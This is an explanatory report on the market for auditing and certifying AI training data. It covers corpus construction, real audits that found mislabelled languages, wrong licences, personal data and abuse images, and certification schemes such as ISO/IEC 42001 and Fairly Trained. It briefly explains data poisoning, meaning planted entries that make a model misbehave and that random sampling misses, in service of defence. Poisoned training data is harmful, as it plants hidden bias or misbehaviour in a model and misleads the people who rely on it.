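# The market for auditing and certifying AI training data, and proposals to require it

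## What does auditing or certifying training data mean?

Training data is the text, code, images and other material from which an AI model learns. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns mostly by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. The contents of that collection affect what information the model can provide, which languages it handles well and which passages it can reproduce. The model's whole training corpus includes both the web text used in the first stage of training (pretraining) and the data used later to teach the model to follow instructions (fine-tuning).

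Auditing training data means examining it, or the practices that produced it, against stated criteria and reporting the findings. Certification is a formal statement by an independent party that the data meets a standard. Developers rarely let outsiders examine their training data. There is a small market for certificates, and some laws require developers to publish an outline of their data. Several proposals would require more of the companies that train the most capable models.

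### How developers assemble a corpus

Most of a corpus usually comes from a crawler, a program that follows links across the public web and saves the pages. Developers add material licensed from partners, conversations from their own users, synthetic data (text that another model wrote), and answers or ratings from human workers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists public internet data, data from third parties, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Developers then filter the data. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company removes hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information.

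Few developers publish the figures needed to trace these steps. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and code Ai2 released in full. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, very short or repetitive pages and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies cut that to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion. Finally, they deleted long passages that recurred across the remaining pages, which left 9.7 billion documents, about one for every 26 at the start.

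Ai2 then added other sources and chose how much of each to use. Developers measure the size of the resulting dataset in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the training mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
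| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Papers in LaTeX format | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

The mix draws on 3.87 billion of the 9.97 billion available documents. To set the proportions, the team trained many small models on different mixtures and used their test results to predict the best one. Code appears about three times, and the highest-scoring web pages up to seven times. The team then trained the model on a further 100 billion tokens of more specialised material, at least 48 billion of them written by models, and then on the fine-tuning data.

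Other corpora differ greatly in size. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) used 20.7 trillion tokens. *Manacá-1B* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese model, used about 20.1 billion tokens in 33.7 million documents, roughly a thousandth as many, because it drew only on openly licensed sources. The public knows only that GPT-6 Astra used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the range OpenAI selected in its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*.

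### Five claims inside "data quality"

Ai2 trained a small classifier to distinguish instruction data, chat transcripts and plain-language explanations from ordinary web text, then used it to give every web page a quality score. A high score means that a page resembles those three kinds of text, which is useful for building a chatbot. But the word "quality" can mislead a buyer, because the score doesn't measure whether the page is true or whether anyone had the right to copy it.

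People who ask for "good data" may mean any of five things: that the data is accurate, that it covers what it should, that it was obtained lawfully, that it contains no harmful content, or that nobody has tampered with it. A dataset can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose a company sells chatbot developers 200,000 questions and answers about medicines. It took 170,000 of them from pharmacy textbooks under licence and got the other 30,000 from a contractor who had copied them without permission from an online pharmacy's customer records.

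Pharmacists check 1,000 entries at random and find 992 correct, so the data is accurate by most standards. Its coverage depends on the buyer. The textbooks deal with adults, which suits a service for adult patients and rules the dataset out for a children's hospital. On lawful origin it fails, however good the answers are. On harmful content it passes, since the company stripped out names, insults and advice on overdosing. (The same filter also deleted the entries on what to do after an accidental overdose, so the coverage got worse.)

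The dataset also fails the last test, because someone with editing rights changed 250 answers to recommend one brand of painkiller. A random sample of 1,000 answers would contain only one or two of these on average, and nearly three samples in ten would contain none. A pharmacist who saw one might well mark it correct, because the painkiller works.

The same tensions appear in real corpora. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that automated filters meant to remove harmful text can also suppress legitimate text in dialects such as African American English. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model whose developers accepted any dataset that its publisher had posted under an open licence on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. How the publisher had obtained the text was not a criterion, but a licence means little if the person granting it never held the rights.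 The team did reject one source after reading samples and finding placeholders where numbers and English words should have been, a defect that a licence check would not have caught.

Given enough readers, an auditor can look for inaccuracies, gaps and harmful content in the text itself, but needs records of the data's history to establish that it was lawfully obtained and has not been tampered with. These records are usually called data provenance. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists what they should hold for pretraining data: the source, collection method and licence terms of each component, the filtering and deduplication policies, the dataset versions used in training, and any approvals or exceptions. It calls for developers to log each step as it happens, in a form that exposes later edits, because the usual documentation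 is a snapshot compiled by hand at release.

Cryptography helps with part of this. *Think Twice* (2026) reports that the developers of Metis-1.6 sealed about 805 billion tokens in 806 files and published a digital fingerprint of the release. Changing a single character would change the fingerprint. But if the medicines company had taken its fingerprint after the 250 edits, the doctored version would match it, so the fingerprint would not reveal the edits.

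### Who does the checking

The terms used in auditing and certification come from older industries such as electrical goods and food. *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines these terms and includes data among the things that may be assessed.

Disclosure is the weakest form, because the developer describes its own data and no one else has to examine it. If the developer also formally states that the data meets a requirement, ISO/IEC call that statement a declaration. In an audit, someone gathers evidence, evaluates it against requirements fixed beforehand, and may conclude that the data does not meet them. Certification is a third party's statement that the data meets the requirements. Accreditation is an authoritative body's statement that a certifier is competent and impartial, so it applies to certifiers and not to datasets. A buyer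 who sees a certificate should ask who, if anyone, accredited the certifier.

Checks also differ by who performs them. In a first-party check, the provider checks its own product. In a second-party check, someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser, does so. ISO/IEC also includes regulators who protect consumers in this category. In a third-party check, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. The category depends on who controls the check, so if the medicines company hires a consultant and directs the work, the check is still first-party. Independence does not guarantee impartiality. For example, a publisher suing a developer over copied books would be independent of that developer but hardly neutral about what it found.

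First-party statements are sometimes enough. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, says that suppliers generally declare their own conformity when failures have minor consequences, penalties deter false claims, or someone can pull bad products from the market. Training data fits that last condition poorly. The medicines company can withdraw its dataset, but this doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

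"Audit" has a looser meaning in AI than in the standards, so readers can infer little from the word "audited" alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading developer as verifying its safety and security claims and evaluating its practices, with deep access to non-public information. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology, and "assurance" when the examiner also looks at the process.

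### Dataset, process or model

A certifier can vouch for a particular dataset, for the way a company handles data in general, or for the finished model. A certificate for one is weak evidence about the others.

Certifying a dataset comes closest to certifying a product. Its strength is that the dataset is fixed, but developers seldom train on data exactly as they received it. A certificate for the 9.31 trillion tokens available for Olmo 3 would not describe the 5.93 trillion the model learned from, which included three times as much code and much less web text. The same is true of our medicines dataset once a developer has filtered it and mixed it with a thousand others.

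Certifying a process follows the model of management-system certification. Carnahan and Phelps explain that in this model an auditor compares a company's documented policies and procedures with a standard, then looks at how the company carries them out. This scales better, since one certificate can cover every dataset the company handles. But a company with a sound procedure can still have a bad dataset. The medicines company, for example, might have an excellent written policy on checking its suppliers' rights but have overlooked one contractor.

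A certificate for a finished model would rest largely on how the model behaves. A tester could ask it about painkillers and notice that it recommends one brand suspiciously often. Good behaviour reveals much less about where the training data came from, because a model trained on stolen records can still give excellent advice. Brundage and colleagues, writing about safety and security rather than data, warn more generally against judging a whole organisation from one component examined in isolation, and they want auditors to cover systems, hardware and governance together. Their warning also applies to audits of training data.

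Whatever is being certified, the choice of standard limits what the certificate can establish. In an example from Carnahan and Phelps, a standard that covers only a coffee pot's cord, and not its heating element, cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe. Similarly, a data standard that covers licences but not tampering cannot establish that the data has not been tampered with.

### Why outsiders cannot judge for themselves

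A buyer of access to a language model cannot inspect a sample of its training data the way a wheat buyer can inspect a handful of grain. In its public summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) writes that its crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data", which excludes almost nothing.

Developers of downloadable models disclose more, though not much more about what the data contains. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation of 41 such models, or groups of models, on 24 points about pretraining. The documentation met the required standard for corpus size in 37 cases, but for the mix of subjects in only three and the mix of languages in only two. None met it for the overlap between training data and the tests used to grade the model. Documentation does not reliably improve with newer releases either. In 24 comparisons of consecutive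 releases in the same family, the score fell in 11 and rose in six. Meta's first Llama report named the data sources and the proportion of each, but later Llama reports contain no equivalent breakdown. A buyer who relies on an old report to understand a new model may be reading about a different corpus.

Publishing all of a model's training data lets businesses check it, but checking still takes a lot of work. Someone reading one document a second without a break would need more than 120 years to get through the Olmo 3 mix. Software can search it faster, if the business knows what to search for and has staff who can interpret the results. Noah Smith of Ai2 therefore goes too far when he says, in VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*, that because the training data is public, businesses can trust that the model took in nothing it shouldn't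 have.

Regulators face the same problem with more legal power but often fewer engineers. Brundage and colleagues argue that shared independent assessments would spare companies and agencies from each evaluating these systems alone, and would give insurers risk data they now lack. They also warn that without such assessments, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost. This is an old problem in markets where buyers cannot see quality.

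### Different people want different checks

Copyright holders want to know about particular works. A novelist may ask whether a given book is in the corpus, where the copy came from and on what terms. The novelist cannot learn this from an average, or from a certificate that 99 percent of the documents are licensed, because the book may be in the other one percent. Answering these questions requires a search of the dataset itself, backed by provenance records.

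A privacy authority asks about people who may never have published anything. Whether a corpus can lawfully include personal details depends on context, so simple filters are unreliable. When Ai2 screened its academic PDFs, Ettinger and colleagues found that a name beside an employer is harmless on a conference paper but sensitive on a bank statement. They decided to judge each document by whether its type was meant for the public, and removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs then remaining. To check the process, an authority would want to examine that rule and its error rate. It would also want to test the model because, as Islam and Zaman note, researchers have recovered training examples containing personal information from models' outputs.

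Business customers worry mostly about fitness for a purpose and about inheriting someone else's lawsuit. A bank choosing between two models by their test scores has good reason to ask whether the test questions were in the training data, since training on the answers inflates a model's score. Safety researchers share that concern for scientific reasons. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which such leakage made meaningless rewards improve a model's scores as much as correct ones did. Safety researchers also look for dangerous material and for data poisoning, the planting of text that makes the resulting model misbehave. An attacker may need to alter only a few hundred entries, so a check designed to estimate averages is unsuitable for detecting poisoning.

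A seal can be useful to one of these groups and useless to the rest. Accountants have long called the resulting confusion the "expectations gap", which Brundage and colleagues define as the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor's narrower mandate covers. For example, if a certifier approved the medicines company's privacy procedures, a hospital could easily take the seal to mean that the answers about painkillers were honest.

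## What have audits of real training corpora found?

Researchers, volunteers and charities have examined several public training datasets. They found text in the wrong language, licence labels that contradicted the creators' terms, photographs of passports and credit cards, and images of child sexual abuse. Each audit looked for only one or two kinds of fault.

### Reading samples by hand

The simplest way to audit a dataset is to read a random sample of it. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues did this in *Quality at a Glance* (2021) for five large collections of multilingual web text. They recruited 51 volunteers who together knew about 70 languages well. For each of 205 language-specific datasets, a volunteer read up to 100 random lines and marked each one as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all. Where the collection paired sentences with translations, the volunteer also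 marked whether the two matched. Volunteers who didn't speak the language they were checking used dictionaries and web searches.

Fewer than half the lines were correct in 87 of the 205 samples, and 15 samples had no correct lines. Much of the "Hawaiian" in one collection, mC4, was Twi, a language of Ghana. Many of WikiMatrix's supposed translations had the same form as the original but a different meaning. For example, an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK was paired with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands.

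| Collection | Contents | Correct, weighting languages equally | Correct, weighting by number of sentences | Samples under half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | Translated pairs | 29% | 54% | 44 of 65 |
| ParaCrawl | Translated pairs | 76% | 83% | 4 of 21 |
| WikiMatrix | Translated pairs | 24% | 51% | 19 of 20 |
| OSCAR | Single languages | 87% | 99% | 11 of 51 |
| mC4 | Single languages | 72% | 93% | 9 of 48 |

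The gap between the two averages helps explain why these faults had gone unreported. More than 63% of mC4's sentences are in eight big languages, where the text is nearly perfect. Someone who sampled the whole collection would conclude that it was fine, even though a team building a model for Hawaiian speakers would get text in Twi. CCAligned's developers had asked people to check their work and reported that over 90% of the documents were correctly matched, but the check covered only six languages.

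These figures don't describe the average language in each collection, because the team chose the smallest datasets and those for which it could find speakers. It also told the volunteers to be forgiving, so the true quality may be worse. On CCAligned, volunteers who didn't know the language agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether text was "correct" or "incorrect". That is good enough to spot a dataset that is mostly junk, but not to tell one that is 85% correct from one that is 90% correct.

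Reading a sample took between two minutes and two hours, but repairing the data was much harder. When Kreutzer and colleagues ran language-identification software over the worst CCAligned datasets, the median share of correct pairs rose from 14% to 44%, but the software also removed more than three-quarters of the correct ones.

### Tracing licences

Reading a document rarely reveals whether anyone had permission to use it, so the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, checked the licence terms set by datasets' creators. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the group traced 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning language models, from 44 widely used collections. For each dataset, an annotator gathered every licence statement in the original paper and on the sites that host or index datasets. The annotator then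 looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data rather than the accompanying software, and recorded whether it allowed commercial use.

GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. Tracing the datasets' licences reduced the share with no known licence to 31%.

Mahari and colleagues also report that Hugging Face's labels were too permissive in 27% of cases, but this figure includes datasets that had no label. A company that used only the 462 datasets Hugging Face labelled as free for commercial use would have had the creators' permission for 176 of them (38%). The creators had forbidden commercial use of 122, and the annotators could find no licence for the other 164. According to Mahari and colleagues, contributors to these sites often mistook a licence covering the code for one covering the data.

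These numbers could change for two reasons. The auditors classed text written by OpenAI's models as non-commercial because OpenAI's terms forbid using it to build competing models, but lawyers dispute whether those terms bind people who obtained the text from someone else. The auditors also accepted the creators' licences without checking whether the creators held the rights to the text.

The group published its results as a searchable tool so that developers could select datasets by the usage terms it had traced. Those terms were getting stricter, with 61% of the audited datasets from 2023 barring commercial use, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years.

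Websites can also withdraw permission after their data has been copied, and the initiative went on to study sites that had done so. Sites usually do this through robots.txt, a file they use to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) shows that this does little for data already in circulation. The paper audits DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion links to web images with their captions, which academics released in 2023 for research on image models. The links came from Common Crawl, which respects robots.txt, but from snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022, before many sites had begun to turn AI crawlers away. When Hong and colleagues downloaded part of the dataset in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, and in about a fifth of those failures the website refused access. The dataset still contained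 the captions and addresses of those images. The download software also ignored the sites' current robots.txt files, although it obeyed tags on individual images.

### Matching images against known abuse material

Auditors use hash matching to look for images of child sexual abuse, because the law restricts who may view them and they are rare enough that a random sample would almost certainly miss them. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes for images they have already identified, so an auditor can check for a match without opening the image. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also match resized or compressed copies.

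The best-known audit of this kind is by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) examined LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image links and captions compiled by the non-profit LAION. Parts of the list had been used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Fortune (2023), Thiel began after a tip from another researcher, who had noticed worrying keywords in a public dataset. Thiel used both kinds of hash, and added classifiers and a search for images that closely resembled the matches.

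404 Media reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset at once and said it had applied "rigorous filters" for illegal content before release (LAION, 2023). When it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later, LAION (2024) complained that it had heard of the findings from a journalist one day before the audit was published, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It said it could have acted sooner with proper notice. This is a fair point, since security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first.

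To clean the dataset, LAION compared its images' hashes with 16.2 million from two child protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with another list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links that matched. As a precaution, it also removed about 65 million links that had both a very high "unsafe" score and suspicious keywords.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to abuse material known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead. The dataset could have contained more such material that the partners didn't know about. According to LAION's breakdown, the two organisations' lists together produced at most 1,147 matches, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236 links came only from Thiel's list. Without Thiel's work, a comparison with 16.2 million hashes would have missed nearly half of the links that LAION removed.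 LAION also used cryptographic hashes, which don't match altered copies.

The cleaned version did not remove existing copies of the old one, which LAION could only urge people to delete or clean. It also did not change models already trained on the old data. However, Runway, which helped develop Stable Diffusion 1.5, took that model off Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

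A more recent audit found such images at a much higher rate in a much smaller dataset. NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train software to detect nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that the centre used image matching and manual review and found nearly 680 images, about one in a thousand, that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. A file-sharing site had offered the collection since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or relied on a classifier trained on it. The site no longer offers the images that the centre identified. Like LAION, the centre did not look for abuse material that was not yet on its lists.

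### Estimating personal information from a sample

There is no list of hashes for people's CVs, so Hong and colleagues needed another method to audit CommonPool. They downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset (12.8 million entries) and ran software over the captions and any text visible in the images. The software made many mistakes, such as taking random digits for account numbers, so the team used it only to pick out candidates, which people then checked.

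The team estimated the number of CVs, for example, by extrapolating from a sample. A keyword search found 3,770 candidates, and 3,634 of the images were still online. Of these, 805 were legible and not obviously fake. The team then looked for each person online, and counted a CV only if a public profile or news report with the same name shared at least three details with it, such as a job title, city or graduation year. That left 168 CVs. Multiplying by 1,000 to scale up from the sample gives 168,000 for the whole dataset, and after allowing for sampling error the team estimated between 136,000 and 200,000. The real number is likely to be higher, because the keywords were in English and many real people have no public profile.

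Hong and colleagues' other main estimate is that between 100 million and 119 million of CommonPool's 12.8 billion images show real human faces that the download software fails to blur. CommonPool's curators had run a face detector over the images so that the software would blur any face it had found. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, from Amazon, over 100,000 random images, and it detected faces in 1,445 where the curators' detector had found none. The team looked at these images and found real human faces in 854. The rest were drawings or false alarms. They then scaled this result up to the full dataset.

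That number is less worrying than it sounds, because most of the missed faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognise. Identity documents are a greater worry. The team found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports and children's birth certificates, but did not estimate totals for these. A sample of this size is good for measuring common faults but can easily miss rare ones.

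The curators had warned that CommonPool very probably contained sensitive data, and said it was for research only. But they released the list under a licence that allows commercial use. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times.

### What the audits reveal about closed corpora

Academics, volunteers or a charity led most of these audits, though researchers at Google Research led the multilingual one. All of the auditors examined public data after its release. By the time they reported, the data had often been in use for years, about two for CommonPool and six for NudeNet. Developers who kept their data secret avoided the criticism that those who published theirs received. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs may encourage developers to disclose even less.

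The findings also apply to the raw training data of closed models, because much of it comes from the same sources. Hong and colleagues note that the developers of Midjourney, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. More direct evidence has since come from Amazon. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, the company scanned its training data in 2025 and reported hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. Google and OpenAI said they had also found and reported suspected material in training data. Meta said it scans but did not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it scans and has reported none.

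Amazon's figures can't be used to calculate a reliable rate. Amazon told Bloomberg that it set its matching threshold so loosely that a high percentage of the reports were false positives. It also said it could not provide details of where the images came from, which left NCMEC unable to act on the reports.

In the first half of 2025, Amazon sent the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) 380,000 reports of child sexual abuse material with a box marked "Generative AI" ticked. None of them concerned an AI-generated image, as Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, but for six months journalists and lawmakers took them as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. The other companies sent NCMEC very few reports, and outsiders can't tell whether they had cleaner data, stricter thresholds or less thorough scans.

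Developers reply that they filter their data more strictly than the makers of open datasets do. Amazon says it removed the suspected images before training. The reply is plausible for abuse images, because large companies have access to hash lists and can pay for specialist staff. Thiel told Fortune that LAION-5B, by contrast, seemed to be the work of enthusiasts with little experience of safety measures. But LAION also used filters, and considered them rigorous until an outsider checked. Careful scanning may be fairly new even at large companies. David Rust-Smith of Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection tools, told Bloomberg of "a big shift in the last year" in requests for help with cleaning datasets.

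The reply is weaker for the other faults. Personal information is harder to filter than known abuse images, because no list exists to match it against and detectors miss much of it. Checking text in small languages requires people who can at least recognise the language, and developers have little commercial reason to hire them. It is therefore reasonable to assume that any corpus built from the open web began with all of these problems, but the finished version may not have them at the rates found in public datasets.

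Even the developer may not know whether its licences permit it to use the data. A company that relied on Hugging Face's labels in 2023 would have had no permission to use 122 of the 462 datasets labelled "commercial", and it could not have identified those 122 by filtering the text, however strictly.

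## Who sells certification of training data, and what does it certify?

A developer that doesn't trust its suppliers' labels can pay someone else to check them. Only a handful of schemes cover training data, and they certify different things. Fairly Trained, a non-profit, certifies that a developer had permission to use its model's training material. Testing firms such as the Swiss company SGS certify a company's procedures for managing data. In South Korea, government-approved certifiers measure how free of errors a particular dataset is. No frontier developer is known to hold a certificate from any of these schemes that covers the contents of its training corpus.

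### The standards a certifier can use

*Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 paper by Timnit Gebru and six colleagues, proposed a common form for describing datasets, which machine-learning researchers lacked. The idea came from electronic components, which come with a sheet giving their operating characteristics and recommended uses. The template has several dozen questions for a dataset's creators about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should use it for, and who will maintain it. The creators answer in their own words, so two honest teams could describe the same dataset too differently for anyone to compare the results. A datasheet is useful to a careful reader, but there is no pass mark and no one certifies it.

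Large companies that use other people's data wanted something shorter and more uniform. In the *Data and Trust Alliance Release* (2023), their consortium, the Data & Trust Alliance, proposed provenance standards based on work by experts from 19 companies. Whoever supplies a dataset would record eight things about it: source, legal rights, privacy protections, date of generation, type of data, method of generation, intended use and restrictions, and lineage, meaning the earlier datasets it came from. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members including American Express, Pfizer and Walmart wrote version 1.0.0, which came out in July 2024.

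The alliance then took its work to OASIS Open, a non-profit that develops formal technical standards. *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance's Data Provenance Standards* (2025) announced a new committee for this work, with backing from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. According to OASIS Open's *Call for Participation*, the committee wants consistent tags on data down to individual tables and columns. Such tags suit a bank's customer records better than a web corpus, which has no columns and whose pages may each have a different owner.

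Companies can use the eight fields without a certificate. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) presents them as an aid to the company's existing process for clearing new datasets, which IBM wants to speed up. OASIS Open's *Data Provenance (DPS) TC* reports that Hugging Face has built the alliance's framework into its model cards, the pages that describe each model on the site. But a completed field only records what the supplier claims. The company in the earlier example, which sells 200,000 questions and answers about medicines, could enter "licensed" under legal rights in good faith, not knowing that its contractor copied 30,000 of them.

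A software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, has the same weakness, because software can't tell whether the developer left a component out. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover models and datasets as well. SPDX 3.0, from 2024, has fields for a dataset's type, size, method of collection, preprocessing, known biases and sensitive personal information. Software can check that a file follows the format and can search thousands of files for one dataset. Such a search would have helped when the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found abuse images in NudeNet, because a company with complete records could have listed within minutes every classifier it had trained on that collection.

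ISO/IEC 5259, a series in several parts, is the closest thing to a general standard for the quality of training data. The final draft of part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2024) lists 23 characteristics of data and ways to measure them. They include accuracy, completeness and consistency, which are familiar from ordinary databases, and balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness, which matter especially in machine learning. Of the five things people mean by "good data", the list covers accuracy and coverage thoroughly. Lawful origin could come under "compliance" or "traceability", but neither harmful content nor tampering has its own heading. Part 2 sets no pass marks for its measures, so each organisation decides how accurate its data must be.

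Only part 3 contains requirements, so it is the part companies can get a certificate for. Its requirements are for a management process, and ISO/IEC (2024) states that part 3 "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". ISO/IEC (2025) wrote part 5 for boards and other governing bodies, and it sets no specific management requirements. Part 3 has also become a European standard with the same text, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Such adoption does not by itself oblige anyone to follow the standard.

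ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is broader still. It covers an organisation's whole system for managing its development or use of AI, and data is one of many topics.

| Standard | What it asks for | Is there a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| *Datasheets for Datasets* | Written answers about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, uses and upkeep | No |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Eight kinds of provenance metadata | None known |
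| SPDX and CycloneDX | Machine-readable fields describing datasets and models | None known; software can check the format |
| ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Measures for 23 characteristics of data | None known for this part alone |
| ISO/IEC 5259-3 | A process for managing data quality | Yes, for the organisation's process |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for AI, including data | Yes, for the organisation's management system |

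### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate says about a dataset

Companies that sell training data have begun to advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Defined.ai, an American vendor, announced one in *Defined.ai Awarded ISO 42001 Certification, Strengthening Leadership in Responsible AI Data* (2026), and presented it as a response to growing demand for "compliant, traceable AI data". The standard doesn't require an auditor to trace the data, though a customer could easily conclude that one had.

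An annex to the standard has five controls on data. An organisation should have processes for managing the data it uses to develop AI systems, document how it acquires and selects that data, define quality requirements and make sure the data meets them, have a process for recording provenance, and set criteria for how it prepares data. It may leave out a control it considers irrelevant if it explains why in its statement of applicability. The certifier interviews staff and looks at a sample of records to find out whether staff follow the paperwork. Certificates of this type normally last three years, with a shorter audit every year in between.

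Suppose the medicines company applies. The auditor reads its procedure for acquiring data, which is excellent, and asks to see how staff applied it to six of the company's 40 suppliers. There is a 15% chance that the contractor with the stolen customer records is one of the six. If it is, the auditor may notice that there is no licence on file and record a failure to follow the procedure. The company could still get its certificate once it had corrected the fault and explained how it would avoid a repeat. If the contractor is not among the six, the auditor will probably not learn of the problem. The auditor might well ask who can edit the company's data and whether the system logs their changes, but would not normally read the data itself, including the 250 answers that someone altered to favour one painkiller.

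The certificate is still useful evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for data, that provenance records exist, and that an outsider has looked at some of them. A buyer can use those records to ask better questions. But the company sets its own quality requirements and the certificate doesn't list them, so a vendor that tolerates one wrong answer in ten can hold the same certificate as one that tolerates one in a thousand.

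Buyers also need to read the scope, because companies in very different businesses hold the same certificate. *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026) describes how BSI, the British standards body, audited the governance, risk management and project delivery of Accelleo, which supplies AI to the defence sector. A certificate with that scope is relevant to a defence ministry hiring Accelleo, but it would provide very little information about the data used to train any model that Accelleo had obtained from another developer.

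An ISO/IEC 5259-3 audit examines data more closely. In November 2025 SGS issued what it calls the world's first such certificate to AI Clearing, a company that uses AI to analyse infrastructure projects. SGS's *World's First ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification for AI Data Quality Management* (2025) lists what the auditors reviewed: how AI Clearing acquires and labels data, its quality metrics and controls, whether it can trace its datasets, how it includes data quality in model development, and how it improves its methods. A company that does all of this well will probably have better data than one that doesn't.

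But SGS overstates what ISO/IEC 5259-3 does when it adds that the standard "ensures" that the data in AI models is accurate, traceable and fit for purpose. The standard has no metrics, so it can't ensure accuracy. SGS's sales page, *ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification*, makes the narrower claim that the certificate confirms the client has implemented the standard's requirements.

### Fairly Trained, from application to renewal

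Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had resigned from Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, launched Fairly Trained in January 2024. It began with nine certified companies, most of them makers of music generators. Its certificate is about consent, and *Licensed Model Certification* requires all training data to be supplied under contract for training by someone with the necessary rights, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or fully owned by the developer. The developer must also thoroughly investigate its suppliers' rights and keep records of the data used to train each model.

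These conditions can be hard to meet. A British novel from 1929 is in the public domain in the United States, but if its author died in 1970 it remains under copyright in Britain until the end of 2040, so it is not in the public domain worldwide. The conditions also apply to any other model that the developer builds on or uses to write synthetic data, so a start-up with a licence for every document in its own dataset will fail certification if it fine-tunes a model that somebody else trained on Common Crawl. However, Fairly Trained accepts a licence from a record label or stock image library as consent, so a photographer whose agency signed such a deal may never have been asked.

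Imagine that a start-up with annual revenue of $3 million has trained a small chatbot on the medicines dataset and some openly licensed text. It would go through these steps:

1. It fills in a short online form, and Fairly Trained gets in touch to explain the written submission.
2. It sends the submission, which describes its data sources, its checks on suppliers and its record-keeping, and pays a $250 fee.
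3. Fairly Trained reviews the submission and may ask for more information.
4. If the submission succeeds, the start-up pays $2,000 and receives the certificate.
5. Fairly Trained re-evaluates the certificate every year, and the start-up pays the annual fee again.

| Applicant's annual revenue | Submission fee | Annual fee | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | $150 | $500 | $650 |
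| Under $500,000 | $150 | $1,000 | $1,150 |
| Under $5 million | $250 | $2,000 | $2,250 |
| Under $10 million | $350 | $4,000 | $4,350 |
| Over $10 million | $500 | $6,000 | $6,500 |

The start-up would truthfully state in its submission that it obtained the 200,000 answers under contract. The submission should fail under the rules, because the medicines company did not have the rights to 30,000 of them. Whether it fails depends on how thoroughly the reviewer questions the start-up about its supplier's own suppliers. A reasonable reviewer might be satisfied if the start-up can produce the textbook licences and a signed warranty for the rest of the answers. Reading the answers would not reveal that any rights were missing.

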